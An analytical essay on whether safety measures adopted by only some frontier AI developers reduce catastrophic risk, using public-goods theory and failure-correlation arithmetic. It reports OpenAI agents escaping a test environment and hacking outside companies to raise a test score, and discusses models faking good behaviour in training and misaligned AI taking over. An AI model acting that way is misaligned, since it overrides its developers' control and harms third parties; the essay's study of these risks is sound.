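# The argument that partial success in AI safety is worth nothing

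## What the argument claims

A small number of organisations, called frontier developers, train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers, including some who work at these companies, think that a future model could cause a catastrophe, and they have proposed measures to prevent it. Only some developers adopt such measures. One argument about AI safety claims that as long as a single developer stays careless, making the others safe achieves almost nothing.

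Suppose four of five frontier developers adopt a safety measure that keeps them from causing a catastrophe. The fifth carries on without it and builds models about as powerful a few months later. The fifth can still cause a catastrophe as large as any the other four could have caused. But only one developer can now cause a catastrophe instead of five, which seems like progress. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two points should carry more weight.

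*AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025), a blog post by someone who had worked at the Montreal research institute Mila, presents the case with other numbers. Nine laboratories build safe systems, and a tenth builds one with harmful goals. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.) Part of the worry is that people would see the well-behaved systems and conclude that the problem was over, while the tenth system, if it were good enough at deception, could follow a plan for years. In another version, the United States and China have safe systems, but Russia rushes out an unsafe one, and its officials gradually hand over surveillance and administration to a machine that only looks trustworthy. Russia need not admit foreign auditors, and it has nuclear weapons. The author still doesn't conclude that the safe systems are worthless, because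 they are the only defence the author can see.

### Catastrophes and safety measures

Writers on this subject use "catastrophe" to mean different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing the worst risks from its models, uses the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Others mean only human extinction. The difference matters because one careless developer might well be enough for a terrible attack but not for extinction.

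Most writers discuss two routes, misuse and misalignment. Misuse means a person uses a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Misalignment means a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the fear is that a capable enough model would escape their control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small example in which its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that the agents hacked into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of agents with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic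 damage. Anthropic had reported milder incidents of its own.

A safety measure can be almost anything that lowers these risks. Some are training methods that make a model more likely to have the goals its developers want. Others are safeguards around the finished model. Those listed in Anthropic's policy include classifiers that screen for dangerous uses, controls on who gets access, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections. Security measures are mainly meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

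Slowing development also counts as a safety measure. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators check that they have done so. He sorts the steps by who can take them. Anthropic can let evaluators into its offices on its own, and it has committed to doing so. Shared limits on the speed of progress require the other companies, probably with government support, and an understanding with China requires governments. So "adopting a safety measure" covers both steps that one company can complete alone and steps that make little sense unless others join. An argument against one company slowing down alone may have little force against a better training method.

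### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave one of the bluntest versions of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. It is a numbered list of his reasons for expecting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Points 4 to 7 are about other developers.

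In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity faces a deadline. He writes that it can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips (GPUs) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five more will be able to. After that, weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, will gain the same ability. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay the deadline. Removing it would require completely stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

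This goes further than the five-developer case, in which persuading the fifth developer seems to be enough. Yudkowsky argues that even an agreement among all of today's leading developers would be only a partial success, because more developers are coming and the agreement would not bind them.

In point 5 he turns to a tempting way out, which is to build only a weak AI that is safe because it is weak. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. If all anyone wanted was an object that does nothing dangerous, a sponge would do. But owning a sponge does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. (His example of the other laboratory is Facebook AI Research, whose leaders, he says, openly disdained talk of AGI safety.)

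Points 6 and 7 follow from this. More developers will arrive within months or a few years, some of them will not hold back, and a careful developer's harmless system will not stop them. So somebody has to use the short period in which few actors have AGI to make sure that nobody builds a catastrophic one later. He argues that people cannot do that unaided, or they could do it today. It takes an AI that can do things its makers could not work out themselves, and an AI that powerful is dangerous unless they have aligned it. His usual example of the scale of action needed is to "burn all GPUs" in the world, though he says that he does not advocate this and that it mildly overstates the power required.

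Yudkowsky calls such a deed a pivotal act, meaning one large action, carried out with an aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic one. Some of his readers use the term more loosely. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that most people picked up the term from context and never read the original definition, which covers actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. That definition is wider because it does not mention rival developers, but the narrow sense is the one that matters in arguments about rivals.

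Yudkowsky had sketched the same idea in September 2021, in an online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment. He said that in the best case, the period in which very few actors have AGI would last three months to two years. Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, which was to build an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a system that writes AI code and models human psychology in detail, which would be even more dangerous than the one in his own example. He has asked people not to report anything in that conversation as his main idea, so the figures are best read as part of one scenario he offered.

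Yudkowsky supports point 7, that no weak pivotal act exists, by noting that people have looked for one and found none. He also argues that this is to be expected, because the rivals are about as strong as the leader and do not want anyone to stop them. These are fair reasons for doubt, but they don't prove the point. They also address only single acts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, another forum post, proposes that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts.

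Points 4 to 7 imply that, for Yudkowsky, the number of careful developers hardly matters. Four developers with safe, weak systems achieve next to nothing, but a single one that can carry out a pivotal act without killing everybody has solved the problem, and it needs no one else's agreement. *AGI Ruin* is therefore an odd text to cite for the view that safety at one developer is worthless, because it makes an exception for a developer that can use its safe system to stop the rest.

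### The four premises

An adopter here is a developer that applies a given safety measure, and a non-adopter is one that does not. The argument, which does not depend on nanotechnology or burning chips, runs as follows.

1. One non-adopter is enough to cause the catastrophe.
2. A non-adopter will reach dangerous capability soon after the leaders.
3. The adopters can neither stop the non-adopter nor protect the world from it.
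4. The adopters' choice does not lead the non-adopter to adopt the measure or to slow down.

Therefore adoption by some developers leaves the risk almost unchanged.

The word "enough" in the opening premise is ambiguous. It may mean that one non-adopter could cause the catastrophe, or that one almost certainly will. The first reading is much easier to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. If the fifth developer may well avoid disaster, then removing the dangers posed by the other four reduces the total risk, which is worth something. Yudkowsky can consistently use the second reading because he thinks that an unaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everybody more or less automatically. Someone who puts the chance of that at one in ten can't use this argument to reach his conclusion.

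The timing premise concerns the lead, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and its rivals reaching it. Yudkowsky estimates this at three months to two years but does not derive the figures. Newer reporting from Axios also suggests a short lead, noting that Chinese models with openly published weights are closing the gap on the American laboratories. But a short lead hurts the adopters only if they can do nothing useful with it, so this premise depends on the next one.

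The writers disagree most clearly about the next claim, that the adopters can neither stop a non-adopter nor protect the world from it. Yudkowsky accepts it for weak systems and rejects it for a system that can carry out a pivotal act. The hopes expressed in the post about nine safe laboratories depend on rejecting it. Amodei's hopes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also depend in part on rejecting it. He writes that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. None of the three shows that defence will keep up with attack, and for some weapons it may not.

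The last premise is that safety practices don't spread from one laboratory to another. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is the field's shorthand for the probability of catastrophe) supports this with an argument from incentives. Safety work takes computing power and time, so without regulation only the cautious laboratories take it up. Amodei believes nearly the opposite. He says that Anthropic's responsible practices have won it recruits, that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". He runs the company that the argument would make pointless, so his account of its influence is weak evidence without outside support. The forum post doesn't offer data either, and its author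 concedes that even the worst laboratories may take up some safety research.

The argument holds only if all four premises are almost entirely true. If the adopters can block half of what a non-adopter might do, or if their example persuades one holdout in three, the risk falls by a corresponding amount and does not stay "almost unchanged."

### What "worth nothing" could mean

People whose views resemble the slogan "partial success is worth nothing" mostly claim something narrower. The mildest claim is that partial adoption, where only some frontier developers apply a measure, is not sufficient, because a serious risk remains even if four of five apply it. Hardly anyone denies this, and Amodei wants legislation because he accepts it.

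A much stronger claim is that partial adoption has almost no marginal value. Marginal value is the reduction in the total probability of catastrophe from one further step, such as one more adopter. The four premises are meant to support this claim. Oddly, it implies that almost all of the reduction comes when the last of the five developers adopts, and almost none from the first four adoptions.

A third claim is that time and money spent on making some developers safe would do more good if spent on getting every developer to adopt safety measures. The forum post on safety research recommends this shift, and asks funders and individuals to move towards lobbying and policy work. Its author even ranks strong research with weak policy below weak research with weak policy, since strong research would leave the reckless laboratories further ahead. But the advice could be right even if partial adoption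 is valuable, as long as policy work is more valuable, and it could be wrong even if partial adoption has very little value, because universal adoption may be out of reach. And if careful developers lead others to follow, partial adoption is a way of reaching universal adoption, so the two don't compete for effort in the way this claim requires.

People easily move from one of these claims to another. In its revision of February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It cited a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic wrote that the total risk depends on several developers, and that if one of them paused while the rest went ahead, the ones "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could end up less safe. That claim is only about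 a pause by one developer. In the headline of *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, PC Gamer turned it into the view that the promise was "basically pointless", and in a caption it asked what the point was of Anthropic being careful.

The policy itself does not go that far. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists what the company still commits to regardless of what competitors do. The company will maintain at least its existing classifiers, access controls and security when its models reach the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and it will report on how it monitors models that might be capable of sabotage. A company that thought its own precautions had no marginal value would have little safety reason to make these commitments, although it might have commercial or legal reasons.

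In a similar case in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios reports that the signatories think no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". This is a claim about the harm to a company that slows down alone, and it leaves open how much safer the world would be if one did so anyway.

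### Partial adoption and partial effectiveness

The discussion so far concerns measures that work wherever developers apply them. A separate doubt is about partly effective measures, which lower the chance of failure at a developer that adopts them but don't remove it. Partial effectiveness can occur without partial adoption, and the reverse is also possible. Five out of five developers might adopt a training method that prevents half of all failures, or four out of five might adopt one that prevents all of them. The objection that one developer still hasn't adopted the measure applies only to the second case. The problem in the first is that the method itself sometimes fails.

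Some of Yudkowsky's remarks seem to apply the same pessimism to effectiveness. In the conversation with Ngo, he said that removing five reasons why something would go wrong "doesn't help much" if two much harder ones remain. This remark is about the causes of failure inside one project, not about rival developers. Someone could accept it and still think that every additional adopter of a working method lowers the risk.

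He also thinks alignment can be worth having without being perfect. In the opening of MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near certainty, and that a developer who managed this could probably get it under 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. So he would place enormous value on a very imperfect success by a single developer if its AI could stop other developers, but would see almost no value in a flawless success with a system too weak to do that.

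## How the risks from several developers combine

Suppose again that four of five frontier developers adopt a safety measure and the fifth doesn't. How much this lowers the total risk depends on how the developers' separate efforts combine into an overall level of safety. Economists have names for the main ways efforts can combine, which come from the study of public goods. These are things such as clean air that benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them.

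### Weakest-link, summation and best-shot goods

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everybody, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many people try for a prize and the community needs just one of them to win.

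In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city's walls to explain the three kinds of good. The city's safety is a summation good if it depends on the overall strength of one wall, which depends on the builders' total work. It is a weakest-link good if the wall varies in height and safety depends on its lowest point. It is a best-shot good if there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

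The argument that partial success is worth nothing treats safety as a weakest-link good, where the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is. Some of Varian's results fit this closely. When people choose their own effort, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. The system also becomes less reliable as more people join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low ratio. If Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker actors will reach dangerous capability, the level of care taken by the least careful developer will keep falling.

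More encouragingly, Hirshleifer also found that people under-provide weakest-link goods less than ordinary ones, because nobody can leave the work to others when the result drops with their own effort. Best-shot goods suffer the most from free riding. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed both predictions. But this only helps if the fifth developer wants to avert the catastrophe and is merely tempted to leave the work to others. A developer that thinks its model is harmless sees no catastrophe to avert.

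Even well-meaning developers could get stuck putting too little effort into safety. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that in a weakest-link game, any equal level of effort is stable, from zero up to the level that the least keen participant would choose, because nobody gains by doing more than the rest. At zero, all the developers are careless, and each is right that being careful alone would achieve nothing.

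Real cases are rarely this pure. In a later note, Hirshleifer described goods that lie between the sum and the weakest link. To calculate the total, you rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give the larger ones less weight. Cornes and Hartley discuss similar "weaker-link" goods, where an extra unit of effort from a low contributor does much more than one from a high contributor, though both help. Someone who thinks of safety this way should worry most about the fifth developer but still be glad that the other four have adopted the safety measures. The claim that their adoption achieves almost nothing requires safety to depend entirely on the weakest link.

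*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the three types mostly to classify kinds of AI safety work. Shared standards for assessing models are an "aggregate effort", the paper's term for summation, and need broad participation because developers might otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Basic safety capacity and monitoring are weakest-link goods, since unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone. Technical breakthroughs, such as better ways of proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, are best-shot goods. One group's discovery could serve everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate resources on finding it.

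They recommend matching the remedy to the problem. If some part of safety needs international coordination, focusing on individual firms wastes time. If single organisations can handle it, negotiating an international agreement may waste time too. This seems sensible, but they don't test their suggestions about where each kind of work belongs. A measure can also start as a task for one organisation and later require coordination. One laboratory may be enough to discover a training method, but every developer then has to use it. Whether having four out of five developers use it is nearly as good as having all five depends on how the developers' failures are related.

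### Independent failures

Suppose there are n developers, and each has some chance of causing a catastrophe over the period in question. Call these chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Failures are independent if a failure at one developer tells you nothing about the chance of a failure at another. The world escapes only if every developer avoids disaster. With independent failures, you find the chance of that by multiplying together each developer's chance of avoiding it, which gives

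Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If one developer cuts its own risk by d, its factor in the product grows by d and the other factors stay the same. The total risk therefore falls by d times the product of the other factors. That product is the probability that no other developer causes a catastrophe, so the cut makes a difference only if all the others avoid one.

If five developers each carry a 20% risk of disaster, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 32.8%, so the total risk is 67.2%. (The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.) Each adopter cuts its own risk to 2%, a fall of 18 percentage points. When the first developer adopts, the chance that the other four all avoid disaster is 41.0%, so the total risk falls by 41.0% of 18 points, or 7.4 points. When the second adopts, one of its four rivals is already much safer, so that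 chance is 50.2% and the total risk falls by another 9.0 points. The third adopter reduces it by 11.1 points, the fourth by 13.6 and the fifth by 16.6.

Each adopter lowers the total risk by more than the one before, and the fifth lowers it by more than twice as much as the first. People who insist on the fifth developer are right that the last adoption helps most. But the first four adopters still bring the total down from 67.2% to 26.2%, about 70% of the reduction that all five achieve together.

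The same calculation is simpler in terms of hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds up the hazards of competing laboratories over time and converts the total H into a probability with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H). A 20% risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.223 and a 2% risk to 0.020, so each adopter removes 0.203 from the total, whatever the others have done. Safety with independent failures is therefore an ordinary summation good when measured as hazard. The reduction in probability grows with each adopter only because a probability can't exceed 100%, so removing some hazard barely lowers the probability while a lot of hazard remains.

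Gan's own illustration has three laboratories and a total risk of 75%, a figure he takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats it as the upper end of a range. If each laboratory contributes a third of the hazard, making one of them perfectly safe would bring the total down to 60%, a second would bring it to 37%, and the third to zero. (This assumes that the others carry on at the same speed, which Gan doesn't expect.)

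Gan models the effect of additional developers in two ways. In his main model, a fixed amount of hazard is divided among all the laboratories, so a newcomer adds no danger if everyone's speed stays the same. He does this to isolate the effect of competition on incentives, and says it is not an estimate of how a real newcomer would change the danger. In the alternative version, each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. Going from three laboratories to five at the same speed would then raise the 75% to about 90%.

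The alternative is closer to Yudkowsky's view, and under it the value of a single adopter falls quickly as the number of developers grows. With ten independent developers, each with a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, the first adopter lowers the total risk by only 2.4 percentage points. With twenty, the reduction is about a quarter of a point, because at least one of the other nineteen is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

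When every developer's risk is high, one developer's improvement barely lowers the total risk. Suppose that five developers each carry an independent 95% risk of causing a disaster. The chance that the first four all avoid one is 0.05 to the fourth power, or 6.25 in a million, so if the fifth cuts its own risk to 5%, the total risk falls by a little under six in a million. If the others then make the same cut one by one, the fourth developer to do so lowers the total risk by only 3.9 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 73.

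So a sufficiently pessimistic person can reach the conclusion of the argument without supposing any link between the developers' failures. But nearly all the work is being done by the 95%. (Each adoption also multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 19, so on a logarithmic scale the first counts as much as the last.)

### Nested failures

Failures are nested when they have a common cause, so that whatever defeats a safer developer also defeats every less safe one. If each developer is a stretch of Varian's wall, independent failures are like a separate storm hitting each stretch, while nested failures are like a single flood of unknown height hitting the whole wall. The water reaches the city if it rises above the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch doesn't help.

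If the developers' failures overlap as much as possible, the total risk equals the largest single risk. With five developers at 20%, it is 20%. If one adopts a safety measure that cuts its own risk to 2%, the total is still 20%, because the other four fail in all the cases where the adopter would have failed. The total also stays at 20% after the second, third and fourth adopt, so the argument that partial adoption is worth nothing is right in this case. When the fifth adopts, the total drops by 18 points, to 2%.

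A more general rule covers both independent and nested failures. The total risk is the chance that at least one of the other developers causes a catastrophe, plus the chance that the adopting developer is the only one that does. If its adoption does not affect the others, it can change only the second part, so its value is the fall in that probability. The chance that one developer alone causes a catastrophe may be fairly large if failures are independent. If they are nested, it is zero for every developer except one that is strictly worse than all the rest.

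Most plausible situations are somewhere in between. Suppose that each non-adopter's 20% risk comes from a 10% chance of a shared failure that defeats all the non-adopters together and a chance of about 11% of a failure specific to that developer. Suppose also that adoption cuts each of these chances to about 1%, and that any shared failure that defeats the adopters also defeats the non-adopters. The table compares this mixed case with the other two.

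| Number of adopters | Total risk, independent | Total risk, mixed | Total risk, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2% | 50.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 44.4% | 20% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 38.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 39.8% | 31.0% | 20% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 23.2% | 20% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |

In the mixed case, the fifth adopter contributes 17 points of improvement, far more than any other, but the first four together still provide about three fifths of the total. Partial adoption is therefore still worth something when a moderate amount of the risk is shared, and the argument holds only if nearly all of it is.

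As the top row shows, linked failures lower the total risk, because five developers that fail together create one chance of catastrophe rather than five separate ones. For a given level of risk from each developer, a shared weakness therefore reduces the total danger, but it also reduces how much of that danger a few careful developers can remove.

How failures are linked also determines whether it is better to halve the risk at all five developers or to eliminate it at only four. If failures are independent, halving leaves a total risk of 41% and eliminating it at four leaves 20%, so four safe developers are better. If failures are nested, halving leaves 10% and eliminating it at four still leaves 20%, so halving is better. Anyone who believes that one careless developer ruins everything should therefore favor partly effective measures that every developer will accept, though I expect few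 of them would welcome that conclusion.

### Why developers might fail together

Nobody has measured how closely catastrophic failures at different developers would be linked, because none has happened. One reason to expect some link is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. If it turns out to be very hard, every developer is in more danger than it thought, even if the developers share no staff, code or methods. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, a reasonable observer would have become more worried about other companies' agents too, and there would have been no reason for that if the risks were independent.

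Shared methods are another reason several developers' safety measures could fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven alignment techniques and ask which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Their interest is in "defence in depth", the practice of using several protections so that if one fails, another can still hold. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one technique.

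Three of the seven techniques are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they like. In a variant, another AI rates the outputs using written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that these three techniques share almost all their failure modes. All three could fail if capabilities jump suddenly, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging work is not much easier than producing it.

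The techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses have larger drawbacks. Scientist AI, for example, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals, and Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They call such a drawback a "safety tax" and think fear of falling behind will probably keep private laboratories from accepting it.

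Dung and Mai analyse correlation between techniques, which raises total risk because a stack of protections fails only if every layer fails. Correlation between developers lowers total risk, for given individual risks, because the group fails if any one developer does. Their analysis also suggests why developers' failures might be linked. If competition pushes all of them towards the same cheap techniques, they will have the same holes in their defences. A condition that defeats those techniques at one company could defeat them at the others, and if one company closed the hole, the others would still have it. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their reasoning about each technique rather than on measured failure rates.

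*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a more ordinary kind of failure by comparing the wrong answers of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Being from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This weakens the hope that models from different companies will have different weaknesses, since frontier developers make the most accurate models.

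Software tests provide slightly more direct evidence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

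Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure is more dramatic but deserves less weight, partly because the models are now old. The measure also subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, which links the errors by construction. For example, two forecasters who ignored the questions and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

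*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that any such finding depends on what you assume independent models would look like and on which models and questions you include, and that different choices can change the conclusion drastically. Wrong answers in a quiz are also very different from catastrophes. These studies make it hard to believe that failures are fully independent, but they are far from showing that failures are nested, since voting still helped in the software experiment.

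Some failures are specific to one company, such as a botched training run or a badly configured test. If a company that has adopted safety measures prevents one of these, its rivals are unlikely to cause the same harm anyway. Partial adoption should therefore help more against these failures than against flaws that all developers share.

### Timing, defence and imitation

The formula treats all the developers' risks as simultaneous. In practice, developers reach dangerous capability at different times, and a later developer's risk depends on what has happened before it gets there. Gan's model, for example, counts danger only during a "takeoff" of about 18 months, from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. On those assumptions, a developer that is a year behind has faced only a small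 part of its risk when the leader finishes takeoff, and whether it faces the rest depends on what the leader does next.

The formula also holds each developer's risk fixed when another adopts, which assumes that adopters can't protect the world from non-adopters and don't influence them. In the example of five independent developers at 20% each, suppose the first adopter's safe models help defend against everyone else's, so that the other four risks fall to 15% each. The first adoption then lowers the total risk by 18.4 points instead of 7.4. With nested failures, it lowers the total by 5 points instead of none.

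Imitation works in a similar way. If the first adopter has a one in three chance of leading a second developer to adopt when it otherwise wouldn't have, the first can be credited with a third of the second's 9.0 points, which raises the first's value from 7.4 to 10.4.

The first adopter could also lead the other four developers to take more risks. If each one's risk rises from 20% to 24%, the whole gain disappears.

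## Which dangers need only one careless developer

The calculations so far counted a catastrophe at any one developer as a catastrophe for everybody, which assumes the argument's opening premise that one non-adopter is enough. The premise is plausible for some dangers. If a single misaligned system took over the world, the number of well-behaved systems that existed beforehand would hardly matter. Other dangers are local. When one company's agents break into another company's servers, the harm falls on the company attacked, and a second careless company would add a second victim.

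### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wisdom. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

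His best-known example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. If a bomb had needed only some metal, some glass and an electric current, almost anyone could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people a few would have wanted to.

According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. No authority can reliably solve global coordination problems either, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it themselves. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dead, or world output cut by more than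 half for over a decade, a threshold well short of extinction. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

Only some of the technologies that Nick Bostrom calls "black balls" in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", meaning ones that would by default destroy civilization, need a single careless actor. A nuclear bomb that is easy to make does, and so does an experiment with a hidden side effect. In the 1940s, for example, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. But Bostrom also imagines a world where a few powerful states each gain by striking first, and another where global warming is much worse than in ours. In the warming case, many people each do a little damage that adds up, so persuading half of them to stop would help a lot.

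### Every project as another draw

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, asks whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Their best guess is that it should do neither, because a single project would hold too much power, but they stress that they are very unsure. Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, replied that they had missed an important drawback of having several projects.

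Scher applies Bostrom's urn to AI systems. Each new AGI is a ball drawn from the urn, either aligned or misaligned. Better alignment research raises the proportion of aligned balls, but every extra project means more draws. Rushed projects may also cut corners, which makes each draw more dangerous, though Scher's point about extra draws would hold even if nobody were racing.

The argument also needs the claim that a misaligned draw does more harm than an aligned draw does good. Scher believes this because he thinks attack is easier than defence. If one group tried to destroy humanity and another with similar resources tried to protect it, he expects the destroyers would win. He points out that people die easily, that threats against a small number of them might be enough to gain control, that terrorists often succeed, and that assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. He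 also thinks engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons favour the attacker. So if one project builds an aligned AI and another builds a misaligned one three months later, he doesn't think the head start would help much.

Some of this evidence is weak. An assassin has to get past one person's guards on one day, while a system trying to take over the world would have to defeat or frighten everybody who could stop it, including people with powerful AI of their own. Scher grants that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard and that some defences would work. But most of the defences he has in mind are forms of central control, such as a treaty banning advanced AI development or tight limits on who can use large amounts of computing power.

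Even if Scher is right about attack and defence, his urn gives little support to the view that partial success is worth nothing. He calls the draws "somewhat independent" and says the world should run, for example, a 5% risk of misalignment as few times as it can. With five fully independent draws at 5% each, the total risk is 22.6%. Making one project perfectly safe lowers it to 18.5%, and making four safe lowers it to 5%. One bad ball still ruins everything in this example, as the premise requires, but making the first four projects safe removes more than three quarters of the risk. The urn supports the view that partial success is worth nothing only if most of the balls are bad or if the projects tend to draw bad balls together.

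Scher still favors careful projects. He would like a tightly controlled process that inspects each new system, uses any aligned ones for alignment research, and builds another only when the people in charge are confident about it.

### Whether one good project can save the rest

Hadshar replied to Scher that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so it isn't obvious to her that going from one project to two or three is bad overall. She is also more worried about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one in a world with powerful aligned systems.

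Scher had argued, in effect, that one careless developer could ruin the outcome for everyone. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson replied that one responsible developer might be enough to save it. That developer could find and share an alignment method that keeps working as systems become more capable, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training methods lead to AI that seeks power, or develop safety practices that other companies can afford to copy.

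Scher accepted that this was plausible but doubted it was likely. He thought companies might refuse to hand a valuable method to competitors. Evidence of danger might persuade the government to stop other companies, which he would count as centralisation, or it might persuade the main developers to hold back, but then others would catch up in one to three years. Still, he estimated that if a laboratory did find and share an alignment method, there was about a 75% chance that it would meaningfully change the level of catastrophic risk. He gave 30% for the evidence and 20% for the safety practices. These are guesses from a comment thread, but they come from the more pessimistic side, and the 75% estimate counts against the claim that partial success is worth nothing.

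Davidson would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two in five chance of solving it. If a lone project's success or failure decides everything, the world has a 40% chance of a good outcome. With five projects, three misaligned systems certainly exist, and the outcome depends on whether the two aligned ones can hold them off. Davidson's preference is therefore right only if the chance of that is above 40%. Scher, who thinks attack is much easier than defence, would presumably put it below 40%.

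The answer may also change with time. Davidson thought that the good apple wins "by a large margin" at the capability levels of the time and would for the next few years. But he conceded that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman, because it might then design weapons that could end the world. This is a large concession, since people who make the argument about partial success mostly worry about superhuman AI.

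In another comment, Scher explained why he expects defence to fail at that stage. He thinks superintelligent systems could make about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. If any of those systems were misaligned, the aligned ones would have to defend the world against every one of these inventions in time. If there were ten such inventions and the aligned systems had an independent 90% chance of stopping each, their chance of stopping all ten would be about 35%.

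The result depends heavily on the figures, though. At 99% for each technology, the chance of stopping all ten is about 90%. The chances also needn't be independent, since a large lead in computing power could help aligned systems against all ten at once. Aligned systems might also catch the misaligned system before it built anything. Scher says that anyone who expects defence to work every time has a heavy burden of proof. That seems fair, but it would be just as hard to prove that some attack is bound to get through.

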